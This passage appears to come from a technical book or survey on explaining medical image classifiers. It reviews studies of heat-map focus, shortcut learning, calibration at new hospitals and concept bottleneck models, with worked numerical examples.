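One approach is to change a network's focus during training and see whether its accuracy on new images follows. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a method for doing so. A person marks the parts of each training image that should not matter, and training then reduces

classification error + λ × Σ (mark × gradient)²

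The mark is 1 for an irrelevant pixel and 0 for any other. The gradient measures how fast the network's output changes with that pixel, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose both borders and rulers predict melanoma in the training images, and the network's score is 3 × border + 4 × ruler. Marking the ruler adds a penalty proportional to 4², or 16. Training then lowers the ruler's coefficient, and the network has to rely on borders to keep its classification error down.

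Ross and colleagues reason that if an explanation faithfully describes what a network does, forcing the explanation to match expert knowledge should also bring the network's behaviour closer to that knowledge. They tested this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6 per cent on the training images and 55 per cent on the test images, although the same design reached 96 per cent on digits without squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant during training returned test accuracy to the level for ordinary digits.

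They also recovered that accuracy without any marks by training a second network with a penalty wherever the first had its largest gradients, which pushed the second towards a different rule. This could help with shortcuts that nobody has listed, though someone still has to decide which of the resulting networks relies on the intended concept.

The digits were an easy case. The network was small and not a CNN, and the shortcut occupied a few pixels that contained nothing else. On CLEVR-Hans3, where the shortcut was the colour of a relevant object, a similar correction barely changed a CNN's test accuracy.

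### Three tasks with a reversed link

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) began with the same expectation and tested it on X-rays in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. In each of their three tasks, an irrelevant feature predicted the label in training and the opposite label in the test.

They trained a standard CNN in six ways, ten times each. One was ordinary training. "Masked" training used images in which the pixels outside an approved region were shuffled. Two more methods, Ross and colleagues' penalty and a variant called GradMask, penalised sensitivity to pixels outside that region. ActDiff ran each image through the network twice, once intact and once with the pixels outside the region shuffled, and penalised the distance between the two sets of activations. The adversarial method trained a second network to tell those two sets apart, while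 the classifier learned to make them indistinguishable.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUC. A value below 0.5 means that the network usually ranks negative images above positive ones, as it would if it followed a shortcut that had reversed. They measured focus by intersection over union, which compares a heat map with the approved region:

intersection over union = pixels in both ÷ pixels in at least one

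For this comparison they kept only the strongest pixels of the heat map, matching the number of pixels in the region. If the region has 100 pixels and 40 of the heat map's top 100 fall inside it, the two sets share 40 pixels and together cover 160, so the overlap is 40/160 = 0.25.

In the first task, which was synthetic, the network had to tell images with one cross from images with two. During training, a box in a bottom corner indicated the answer, but in the test the box was in the other corner. The ordinary network relied on the box and had an AUC of 0. All the other methods reduced this failure, although training with the two sensitivity penalties was unstable and never reached the best results. Across all the training runs, overlap and AUC rose together. One exception was the network from masked training, which classified well even though its heat maps still marked the box.

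The second task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from a Spanish and an American collection. In training, 90 per cent of the patients with the condition came from the Spanish collection, but in the test 90 per cent came from the American one. The approved region was a circle that left out the edges, where the two collections differed visibly. The third task was to detect pneumonia, with boxes around the affected areas. In this task, pneumonia was linked to the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the patient, either front to back or back to front. The researchers also built versions of both tasks without these links.

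Each cell of the table gives the AUC in the test, followed by the overlap for heat maps made with integrated gradients.

| Training method | Heart, site link | Heart, no link | Pneumonia, view link | Pneumonia, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.20 / 0.05 | 0.76 / 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.90 / 0.39 | 0.56 / 0.08 | 0.50 / 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.68 / 0.02 | 0.60 / 0.05 |
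| Adversarial | 0.68 / 0.32 | 0.92 / 0.40 | 0.62 / 0.05 | 0.65 / 0.04 |
| GradMask | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.94 / 0.48 | 0.49 / 0.08 | 0.75 / 0.11 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.21 / 0.05 | 0.75 / 0.10 |

In the pneumonia task with the view link, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. In the heart task without a link, GradMask raised the overlap from 0.42 to 0.48 but the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94. ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures in the heart task with the site link, but their gains in AUC, 0.03 and 0.04, were smaller than the standard deviation of 0.05 between runs of the ordinary network. Masked training had a higher AUC in that task with much less overlap.

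Viviano and colleagues found no relationship between better generalisation and better focus in the real data, and they now doubt that heat maps can diagnose a network that has learned the wrong thing. They note that their samples were small, that the reversals were severe, and that all the real data were medical. Their methods also can't remove a shortcut that lies inside the approved region. This probably matters for the pneumonia task, because the view affects how both the lungs and the shoulders look.

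The overlaps in the pneumonia task were also very low for every network. A heat map that picked pixels at random would score about 0.05 against a box covering a tenth of the image, so the scores could not fall much further. The results are strong evidence that overlap is an unreliable guide to accuracy, but weaker evidence about focus itself, because a heat map does not always accurately show what a network uses.

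### When a heat map misreports the network

A heat map's overlap with an expert's mask depends on both what the network uses and how well the map represents it. In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad compared several heat-map methods on one classifier and found that two popular ones often overlapped each other by less than 0.4. Heat maps also tend to cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a bird's belly, so a network that focuses on the right object can still get a low overlap score.

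In *VISFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal studied networks that answer questions about pictures, and separated whether an explanation is faithful to the network from whether it matches a person's. They measured faithfulness by keeping or removing the objects the explanation rated as important and recording the change in the network's confidence. Among the most faithful explanations, the network answered correctly about 90 per cent of the time when the explanation fully matched a person's, and only about 12.5 per cent of the time when the two disagreed most. Among unfaithful explanations, the match had essentially no relationship with accuracy. Poor heat maps could therefore explain part of the weak relationship in the X-ray tasks.

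However, better explanations might not be enough. Ying and colleagues also tested behaviour directly, for example by checking whether an answer stayed the same when irrelevant objects changed. Across many networks, accuracy on ordinary test data correlated at 0.863 with accuracy on shifted data. Adding the three behavioural tests to the prediction gave a correlation of 0.852, so they did not improve it. The shifted data differed mainly in how the questions were worded, so visual focus may have mattered less than it would at a new hospital.

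Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, found a similar problem with brain scans. They trained a CNN to give consistent heat maps when a scan was flipped or cropped, and the share of the heat map inside the tumour rose from 11 to 18 per cent. On three tests of whether the marked regions affected the output, one result improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. For tumours of the pituitary gland, the ordinary network was about 95 per cent accurate with only 3 per cent of its heat map inside the tumour. Either the network used something outside the tumour, which earlier work had shown to be possible with this collection of scans, or the heat maps missed what it used.

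Changing a heat map to match doctors' judgments more closely can make it less faithful to the classifier. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) presents a method that combines the classifier's evidence with a second source of information that the classifier has no access to. Its maps matched radiologists' boxes better at loose thresholds, but for all three classifiers tested, they were a worse match for how covering parts of the image changed the classifier's output.

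### Evidence that better focus helps

Several recent methods that guide a network's focus improve accuracy on new kinds of images. *VISFIS* combines four kinds of feedback from people's markings. On one set of computer-generated scenes, it reached 43.8 per cent accuracy under shift, compared with 39.1 per cent for the best method without such feedback. Random markings lowered accuracy, so the content of the feedback mattered. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) describes a classifier trained together with a component that learns which regions are relevant. After training on one photograph collection, the classifier reached 96.6 per cent accuracy on another, compared with 91.9 per cent for the strongest alternative. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) reports strong results on most pairs of training and test collections.

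The last two papers credit their gains to features that stay reliable across collections. This is plausible, but their methods change more than focus, and the success of a training method does not show that a focus score could pick the more accurate of two finished networks. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) more cautiously treats the link between good focus and correct answers as an association, even though its experiments showed that access to object masks and replaced backgrounds could not fully explain its gains in accuracy.

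A large improvement in focus can also bring little or no gain in accuracy. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, trained networks to keep their heat maps inside radiologists' boxes on chest X-rays. For a CNN, the share of the heat map inside the boxes rose from 0.140 to 0.625, while average precision over 14 findings rose only from 0.635 to 0.669. For one transformer, the share rose from 0.060 to 0.403, while average precision fell from 0.539 to 0.535. The test images came from the same collection as the training images. Each network was trained only once, so the small differences in precision may be noise. Better focus also improves accuracy little when the collection has no strong shortcut.

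Together, these studies support guiding a network away from a known shortcut that is likely to fail, but they give much less support to using a focus score to predict a network's accuracy on new images.

### Using the right border and getting the wrong answer

A network can focus on the correct feature and still classify new images inaccurately. For example, a network that uses irregular borders may detect them poorly or give them the wrong weight in its prediction.

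The network may misread the border, for example by mistaking a hair across a smooth edge for a notch. It may also read the border correctly but give it too much weight. If 20 per cent of benign lesions have irregular borders, a network that labels every lesion with an irregular border "melanoma" will misclassify all of them, even though it is using the intended concept. The retinopathy network may have had this kind of fault, since it seemed to give a genuine sign of disease too much weight in mild cases.

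New images can make either problem worse. Suppose a new clinic's photographs are slightly blurred, and the network detects 60 per cent of melanomas instead of 90 per cent, so that it misses 120 out of 300 instead of 30. Its heat maps could still mark the border, and moving its activations towards "irregular border" could still raise the melanoma logit in every image. A new group of patients could have a similar effect if their melanomas looked different or harmless lesions with uneven edges were more common.

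### The same network at two clinics

The network's predictions can become less trustworthy when melanoma is rarer, even if the network classifies every kind of lesion as well as before. Suppose it detects 90 per cent of melanomas (its sensitivity) and clears 90 per cent of benign lesions (its specificity). A specialist clinic and a screening programme each use it on 1,000 lesions.

| | Specialist clinic | Screening programme |
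|---|---|---|
| Share of lesions that are melanomas | 30% | 2% |
| Melanomas | 300 | 20 |
| Melanomas labelled melanoma | 270 | 18 |
| Benign lesions labelled melanoma | 70 | 98 |
| Chance that a "melanoma" label is right | 270/340 = 79% | 18/116 = 16% |
| Chance that a "benign" label is right | 630/660 = 95% | 882/884 = 99.8% |

The network uses the same border in the same way at both places, and its overall accuracy is 90 per cent at both. But a "melanoma" label is usually right at the clinic and usually wrong in the screening programme. With sensitivity s, specificity c and prevalence p (the share of lesions that are melanomas), the chance that a positive label is right is

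sp / [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)]

No concept test measures p, because p depends on the patients, not the network. A 16 per cent chance would not justify surgery, but it may still justify a second look by a dermatologist, who would see 116 patients instead of 1,000.

### Trusting a network and trusting one prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, distinguishes trusting a model from trusting an individual prediction enough to act on it. Most concept tests address trust in the model. A TCAV score of 0.9 for irregular borders means that strengthening this concept in the model's internal representation would raise the melanoma score for nine in ten of the melanoma photographs tested. The score does not identify the exceptions, and it is not direct evidence that the model labelled any of the photographs correctly.

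An explanation of one photograph seems closer to what a patient needs. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether such explanations reveal wrong predictions. They trained a CNN and a transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For each prediction they calculated

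enrichment = share of the heat map inside the chest ÷ share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest covers 60 per cent of the image and contains 90 per cent of the heat map, the enrichment is 1.5. A heat map spread evenly over the whole image would give 1. For the CNN's positive predictions, the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, whether the predictions were right or wrong.

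The researchers then calculated how often a correct positive prediction had a higher enrichment than a wrong one, and did the same for the network's confidence, measured as the distance of the logit from the decision threshold. A value of 0.5 means that the measure is no help in spotting errors. These are the results for the CNN:

| Site | Positive predictions that were right | Enrichment | Confidence |
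|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 36% | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 53% | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 43% | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Enrichment helped detect errors only in Hanoi, and it helped less than confidence did. When the researchers combined the two using weights fitted on NIH data, adding enrichment made error detection in Hanoi worse. More concentrated heat maps were associated with slightly more errors in the NIH data but fewer in Hanoi. Much of this reversal probably occurred because the network reported a different mix of diseases at each site. Even after refitting the weights in Hanoi, the researchers found no clear benefit from adding enrichment for positive predictions.

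The study's measure of focus is coarse, since a heat map on the wrong lung counts as inside the chest. Overlap with the diseased area might predict accuracy better, but nobody has marked that area for a new patient. The result also fits the border example, because a convincing false positive contains something in the chest that looks like disease. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use the heat maps, so an expert might notice clues that the enrichment score misses.

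A model's confidence is only a modest guide to whether its prediction is correct. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the CNN's positive predictions reduced the share that were wrong from 57 to 42 per cent, so a doctor deciding about one patient would still need other evidence.

### Calibration at a new hospital

For an individual patient, the network's stated probability is useful if it is calibrated. Of the lesions to which a calibrated network gives an 80 per cent chance of melanoma, 80 per cent are melanomas. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, warns that calibration can fail in a new population even when the network still ranks patients by risk equally well. It cites a nine-year study of seven models that predict kidney injury. The models' ability to rank patients stayed stable, but their calibration deteriorated.

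The two clinics show how this happens. An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1. If the network was calibrated at the specialist clinic and only the prevalence has changed, its odds in the screening programme need multiplying by

(2/98) ÷ (30/70) = 1/21

The odds become 4/21, which is a probability of 16 per cent. The correction doesn't change how the patients are ranked, so it has no effect on AUC, but it changes what a doctor should conclude from the probability. It works only if melanomas look the same at both places and benign lesions do too.

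Adjusting a classifier's probabilities using images from one hospital can make it more confident in its errors at another. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two CNNs on X-rays from Stanford and tested them on X-rays from a different American collection. They used temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T, and chose T on held-out Stanford images. The best values were between about 0.75 and 0.82. With T = 0.8, a logit of 2 becomes 2.5, and the probability rises from 88 to 92 per cent. On the second collection, the scaling made the networks more confident in their wrong predictions for both diseases tested. One network's average confidence in its errors on collapsed lungs rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The team had only 202 images for choosing T. A larger set might have given better values, but they would still have been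 fitted to the first hospital.

Zhang and colleagues also examined heat maps for the CNN whose AUC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.935 to 0.810. The heat map centred on the upper right lung in 15 of the network's 18 confident correct predictions, as it did in all 8 confident false positives. A reviewer who saw only that the network was looking at a lung would have had no reason to reject the false positives.

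### External tests and subgroups

An external test measures accuracy at a new site directly instead of inferring it from focus. It can also reveal problems that don't show up in the AUC. When Chapagai and colleagues moved their CNN from NIH to Stanford data, it still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs above other patients fairly well (AUC above 0.82). But at the threshold chosen on NIH data, it detected less than 1 per cent of patients with fluid, compared with 42 per cent at NIH. Choosing a new threshold on local images could correct much of that failure.

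The external images need to resemble those the network will be used on. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares four collections using only one X-ray view, because view is a well-known source of distribution shift. This helps isolate other differences between hospitals, but the results can't show how a network would perform on the excluded view. An external test can also miss a shortcut shared by both sites, as DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 study suggested, so the earlier checks of focus are still needed even if the network does well on it.

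The evaluation also needs separate results for different groups of patients. If the melanoma network is 95 per cent accurate for nine tenths of patients and 45 per cent accurate for the rest, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90 per cent. The smaller group might have a skin tone that was rare in training, or attend a clinic with an older camera. A concept test averaged over all patients could hide the same weakness.

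Small groups make such results uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that the better of their two networks for detecting collapsed lungs did worse than the other on a subset with only 20 cases, but the margins of error were too wide to tell whether the change was real. If the melanoma network catches 9 of the 10 melanomas in a group, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent. If it catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 82 to 95 per cent. In a screening programme where 2 per cent of lesions are melanomas, a team would need about 5,000 photographs from that group to find 100 melanomas.

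## Whether building the concepts into the network removes the doubt

All the tests so far apply to networks that learned only to get the label right. Developers can instead design a network so that its label has to come from named concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts the concepts in an image and then predicts the label from them, much as the network with an object table did in the CLEVR-Hans experiment. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as two functions:

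predicted label = f(g(x))

The concept detector, g, turns the image x into one score per concept. The label head, f, turns those scores into a label and receives nothing else from the image. Developers can convert an ordinary CNN to this design by resizing one layer to one unit per concept and penalising wrong concept scores during training. They need a label for every concept in every training image.

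### Correcting a concept and watching the label change

Suppose the label head of a melanoma network computes

logit = 2 × asymmetry + 3 × irregular border + 2 × uneven colour − 3

For one photograph, the concept scores are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. The logit is 0.4 + 2.7 + 1.0 − 3 = 1.1, which gives a 75 per cent probability of melanoma. A dermatologist notices that the "irregular" edge is a hair lying across a smooth one, and sets the border score to 0. The logit falls to −1.6 and the probability to 17 per cent. With an ordinary CNN, she would have to edit the photograph or find a change to the activations that affected only borders.

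Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on 36,369 knee X-rays, graded for arthritis from 0 to 3 and labeled for ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Replacing two predicted concepts with radiologists' labels reduced the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

They compared three ways to train the model. In independent training, the label head learns from the true concept labels, and the detector learns separately to predict them. In sequential training, the detector learns first, and the label head then learns from its predicted scores. In joint training, both learn together by reducing

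label error + λ × concept error

where λ sets how much the concepts count. The table compares the errors on the knee X-rays and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| Training | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

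The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knees but reduced it somewhat on birds. The independent model did best once all ten knee concepts were correct, because its label head had learned from correct concepts, although joint training looks like the best choice by accuracy alone. In a joint model with λ at only 0.01, correcting the knee concepts made the grades slightly worse, because the model's scores no longer measured the concepts they were named after.

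Koh and colleagues also gave each bird species its own kind of background in training and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds, and the bottleneck models 48 to 50 per cent. Several species share a concept such as a black wing, so the concept appears against several backgrounds in training and its detector is less likely to rely on any one of them. The researchers caution that this advantage depends on the concepts and on the type of shift between training and test data.

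### What the unit called "irregular border" detects

A bottleneck model largely establishes the Use premise, because the label head receives only the concept scores. But the concept detector is an ordinary CNN, and training rewards it for predicting the border labels from whatever image features work. The "irregular border" unit can therefore learn to represent rulers, as a CAV can. Measurement and Exclusivity then fail, even though every input to the label head is named after an approved concept. High accuracy on the concept labels does not rule this out.

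Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made heat maps for individual concepts in the bird model. With both joint and independent training, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. The researchers suspect that heat maps may be poorly suited to this job, so the finding needs support from a test that alters the image itself.

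In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher removed the bill from a bird photograph, and the detector still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. For two of those three concepts, it did so even after they removed the whole head. A detector can do this because the bird's other features indicate what kind of bill it probably has.

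The researchers then studied the problem with computer-generated scenes of six solid shapes, where they could control which shapes appeared together. When a torus and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) always appeared together in training, the detector recognised the torus with 99.5 per cent accuracy in new scenes without that link, but the icosphere with only 43.1 per cent. When cubes and spheres were paired instead, it learned neither properly, with accuracies of 66.1 per cent for cubes and 78.4 per cent for spheres. Icosphere accuracy started to fall once the correlation reached about 0.9, and at lower correlations when there were fewer training images. A standard test set with the same correlation as the training images did not reveal the fault.

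Accuracy on images that contain only one of two linked concepts is more useful. For the melanoma network, a team would check the "irregular border" score on lesions with irregular borders and even colour, and on lesions with smooth borders and uneven colour. Heidemann and colleagues also found that giving such images more weight in training raised icosphere accuracy from 71.9 to 80.6 per cent at a correlation of 0.94. This weighting can't help if the training set has no such images.

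### Playing cards and chest X-rays

The bird photographs are an unusually hard test of whether detectors look in the right place, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels by majority vote. A photograph could therefore carry the label for a part that was out of view. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues argue in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) that such labels are the problem, and that the same kind of model can learn meaningful concepts from better data.

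The researchers made pictures of three playing cards, with the cards as concepts and the poker hand as the label. In two versions, the cards appeared in many different combinations. In a third, each type of hand always contained the same three cards, so the two and four of hearts, for example, never appeared apart. Concept accuracy was above 99.9 per cent in all three versions. The researchers also measured how much of each concept's positive relevance in a heat map fell on the correct card. An even spread over the three cards would give a third. With varied combinations, the share was mostly between 70 and 80 per cent. With fixed combinations, it was low for most cards, though the detector learned a few that had appeared in more than one hand.

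The experiment shows that the bottleneck design does not itself prevent a detector from using the right part of the image. It also shows that concept accuracy is a poor guide to which part a detector uses, since the models with good and bad heat maps had almost the same accuracy.

Results on real chest X-rays were mixed. Furby and colleagues used 13 findings as concepts and trained on labels that software had extracted from radiology reports. The detector produced different heat maps for different findings, unlike one trained on fixed combinations. But even in the best averages, just under 40 per cent of the relevance fell inside the areas that radiologists had outlined, and for some findings the detector trained on fixed combinations scored higher. Cards are also easier than skin lesions because each concept has its own place in the picture, unlike a lesion's border and colour.

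### How a concept score can carry extra information

A unit can detect its concept perfectly and still pass on something else. Take 200 lesions, all with irregular borders, of which 100 are melanomas. Suppose the border score is 0.95 for the melanomas, which have rulers beside them, and 0.75 for the benign lesions, which do not. Rounded to the nearest whole number, the score is correct for all 200. But a label head can learn

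logit = 20 × border score − 17

which gives 2 for every melanoma and −2 for every benign lesion. It classifies all 200 correctly, although the true concept is the same for all of them and could do no better than a coin toss. If a dermatologist now confirms the irregular border of a benign lesion by setting its score to 1, the logit jumps from −2 to 3 and the probability of melanoma from 12 to 95 per cent. Her correct information has made the prediction wrong.

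Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the label, c is the yes-or-no concept, ĉ is the score, and H is the uncertainty that remains about the label. In the example, one bit of uncertainty remains when we know only the concept, and none when we also know the score, so the leakage is one bit.

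Joint training encourages leakage because the detector can reduce the label error by putting extra information into the scores. Margeloiu and colleagues measured the effect by training knee models that each used a single concept. For comparison, they trained a model that received the true value of that concept instead of the X-ray. The first column of figures averages the errors over the ten concepts.

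| Source of the concept scores | Average error with one concept | Error with all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

A joint model with one concept predicted the grade nearly as well as one with ten, and far better than the true value of that concept alone would allow. Its single unit must have carried a lot of information about the grade beyond the concept itself.

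Sequential models also did slightly better than the true values, which is more surprising because their detectors never received the grade. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed how this can happen in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a detector for the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were always absent. A second network then used the two scores to decide whether each digit was odd or even. It was right 69 per cent of the time, whereas the true concepts would have allowed only 50 per cent. A score reflects how far an image is from the concept's boundary, so even the scores for absent concepts help to tell the digits apart.

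Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' examples, the label was positive if at least two of three independent concepts were present. Predictions based on only two of the concepts could reach an AUC of at most 0.875. A joint model with units for only those two reached 0.999, so its scores also contained information about the third.

Passing only rounded, yes-or-no concepts to the label head would remove the leak in the melanoma example, but many yes-or-no answers together can still encode extra information, as Mahinpei and colleagues found with random concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a training requirement that the concept also predict the unit's value, which leaves less room for anything else in the unit. Developers also have to notice the problem first, and *If Concept Bottlenecks are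 the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage does not directly affect performance. Its test is to predict the label from the concepts least related to that label, and check whether the learned scores do better than the true concepts.

### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because concept lists are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model without the concept "scales" can't reliably identify reptiles unless the information gets through some other way. In experiments on the bird photographs, models that limit leakage did lose more accuracy when concepts were missing. The paper calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and proposes training the label head to do well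 when all the concepts are correct.

This is a good answer to the problem of the dermatologist whose correction made things worse, but it does not help much with trust, because the extra information could come from a ruler as easily as from a real sign that nobody had listed. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a general problem of deep networks. That is reasonable in a paper about bottleneck models, but a hospital would still need to know what information had leaked.

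### Swapping detectors and label heads

If "irregular border" has the same meaning in two models, the detector from one should work with the label head from the other. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) used this as a test in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. On the bird photographs, five jointly trained models averaged 70.7 per cent accuracy with their own heads and 70.2 per cent with each other's. The researchers then used drawings of coloured shapes, with ten concepts and five classes, and reduced the weight on the concepts.

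| Weight on concepts (λ) | Accuracy with own head | Accuracy with swapped head | Concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

At the lowest weight, the models were almost perfectly accurate with their own heads but no better than guessing with another model's head. Each detector had learned to encode information in a way that only its own head could use. Training one detector with five heads at once makes this less likely, and at a weight of 0.1 it raised accuracy with swapped heads from 26.1 to 48.6 per cent.

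The swap detects codes that differ between models, but it would miss a shortcut that all of them learned from the same photographs. If rulers accompany irregular borders throughout the training set, five detectors can all respond to rulers and exchange heads without any loss. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez acknowledge this kind of problem with an example of wings that always appear against a blue background.

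### Adding a bottleneck to a finished network

Few image collections have concept labels, so developers often use a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. They freeze a trained network, learn a direction in its activations for each concept, and train a new label head on the resulting scores. The concept labels come from a different image collection or from a model that matches pictures with text.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept directions with random ones. On a benchmark of 100 everyday classes, models with real concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random directions. The reason is simple algebra. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and two meaningless "concepts" have the scores

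c₁ = a₁ + a₂ and c₂ = a₁ − a₂

The label head can recover a₁ as (c₁ + c₂)/2 and a₂ as (c₁ − c₂)/2, then compute whatever the original network did. With enough directions, the bottleneck no longer restricts what the label head can compute.

The researchers therefore tested the concepts separately on Elements, the synthetic shapes that Nicolson and colleagues designed. They compared the trained label head with a fixed head that applied the true definition of each of the 36 classes. If the concept scores are right, the fixed head should work too.

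| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Accuracy, trained head | Accuracy, fixed head |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from an object detector guided by text | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of the failures was visible with the trained head. In the last row, 85 per cent of the concepts were correct, yet the fixed head did little better than guessing. This can happen because most concepts are absent from any one image, so a detector that misses nearly every concept present can still be right most of the time.

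Random labelling errors did little harm because they cancelled out over many images, but systematic errors, such as labelling a "boat" wherever there is water, do not cancel. When concepts are learned from a different collection of images, Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the two collections apart. In their experiments, the more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9. A team could run this check on images from a new clinic without labelling any concepts in them.

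### Auditing the concept scores

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tests concept scores by changing regions of a retinal photograph and recording how each score shifts. It then fits a simpler model that predicts the shift from the regions changed, giving more weight to images that stay close to the original. The audit rates the explanation on attribution accuracy, fidelity, faithfulness, stability and consistency.

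The researchers compared concepts from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, with concepts from a vision-language model. The simpler model explained 85 per cent of the variation in the MedSAM scores, and MedSAM was also better at locating concepts. The vision-language model was more faithful for blood vessels and more stable under some image defects. A user would therefore have to audit each concept separately.

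The 85 per cent figure shows that the simpler model predicts the concept scores well, but it could be just as high for a "border" unit that responded consistently to rulers. Checking whether the influential regions lie where the concept does tells us more about the Measurement premise, although this check can't distinguish between two properties of the same region. An audit of concept scores also doesn't test how the label head uses them.

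### Detectors that see only one part

A stricter design keeps evidence that a detector should not use out of its input. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) tried this in *What You See Is What You Certify*, using computer-generated birds whose species depends on the combination of five parts, including the beak, wing and tail. Their system crops the picture around each part and passes each crop through the detector separately. It then compares the results with a list of species and issues a certificate only if the visible parts match exactly one. Otherwise it gives no answer.

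The researchers trained on 40 of the 50 species, which together included every type of part, and tested the certificates on the other 10.

| Detector | Wrong certificates | Images certified |
|---|---|---|
| Joint concept bottleneck model | 93.3% | 46% |
| Same, trained and tested only on parts it could locate | 60.1% | 36% |
| One network per part, each given the whole image | 33.0% | 32% |
| Same, trained and tested only on parts it could locate | 5.6% | 49% |
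| One network per part, each given only its crop | 0.4% | 52% |

The joint model read parts with 94 to 99 per cent accuracy on familiar species, but read only 26 per cent of tails correctly on the new ones. It often reported the part that usually went with the others in training, and so described an unfamiliar bird as a familiar species. Strict isolation was not essential. Fewer than 1 per cent of the certificates were wrong even when the crops were three times as wide and contained 2.7 other parts on average. The researchers have not established why training on the full image is so much worse.

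A certificate is safer when at least two parts rule out each other species, because it can then be wrong only if at least two parts are misread. None of the 1,195 such certificates on the birds was wrong, compared with 22 of the 3,529 that depended on a single part. But misreadings can share a cause. On real traffic signs, all 29 certificates for new signs that met this two-part condition were wrong, and in 16 of them one detector had misread both the symbol and the text.

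Separate crops reduced the overall rate of wrong certificates on new traffic signs from 99.8 to 67 per cent, which Ngo and colleagues call far too high. Cropping also doesn't separate concepts that appear in the same region. Cropping a skin photograph to the lesion, for example, would leave the lesion's border and colour in the same crop. It would remove a ruler beside the lesion, but not hairs, ink on the lesion, or the camera's effect on the pigment.

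### Contributions that add up exactly

Most concept explanations only approximate what a network computes, which is why the discovery methods that Kumar and Ahuja tested could not rebuild its logits. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, avoid the approximation by making the concepts part of the calculation. A sparse autoencoder inside the network converts one layer's activations into a small number of active concepts, and the later layers receive only what it rebuilds from them. The layers are of a special type, called B-cos, whose output is always a weighted sum of their inputs, with weights that depend on the image. As a result,

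logit = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + …

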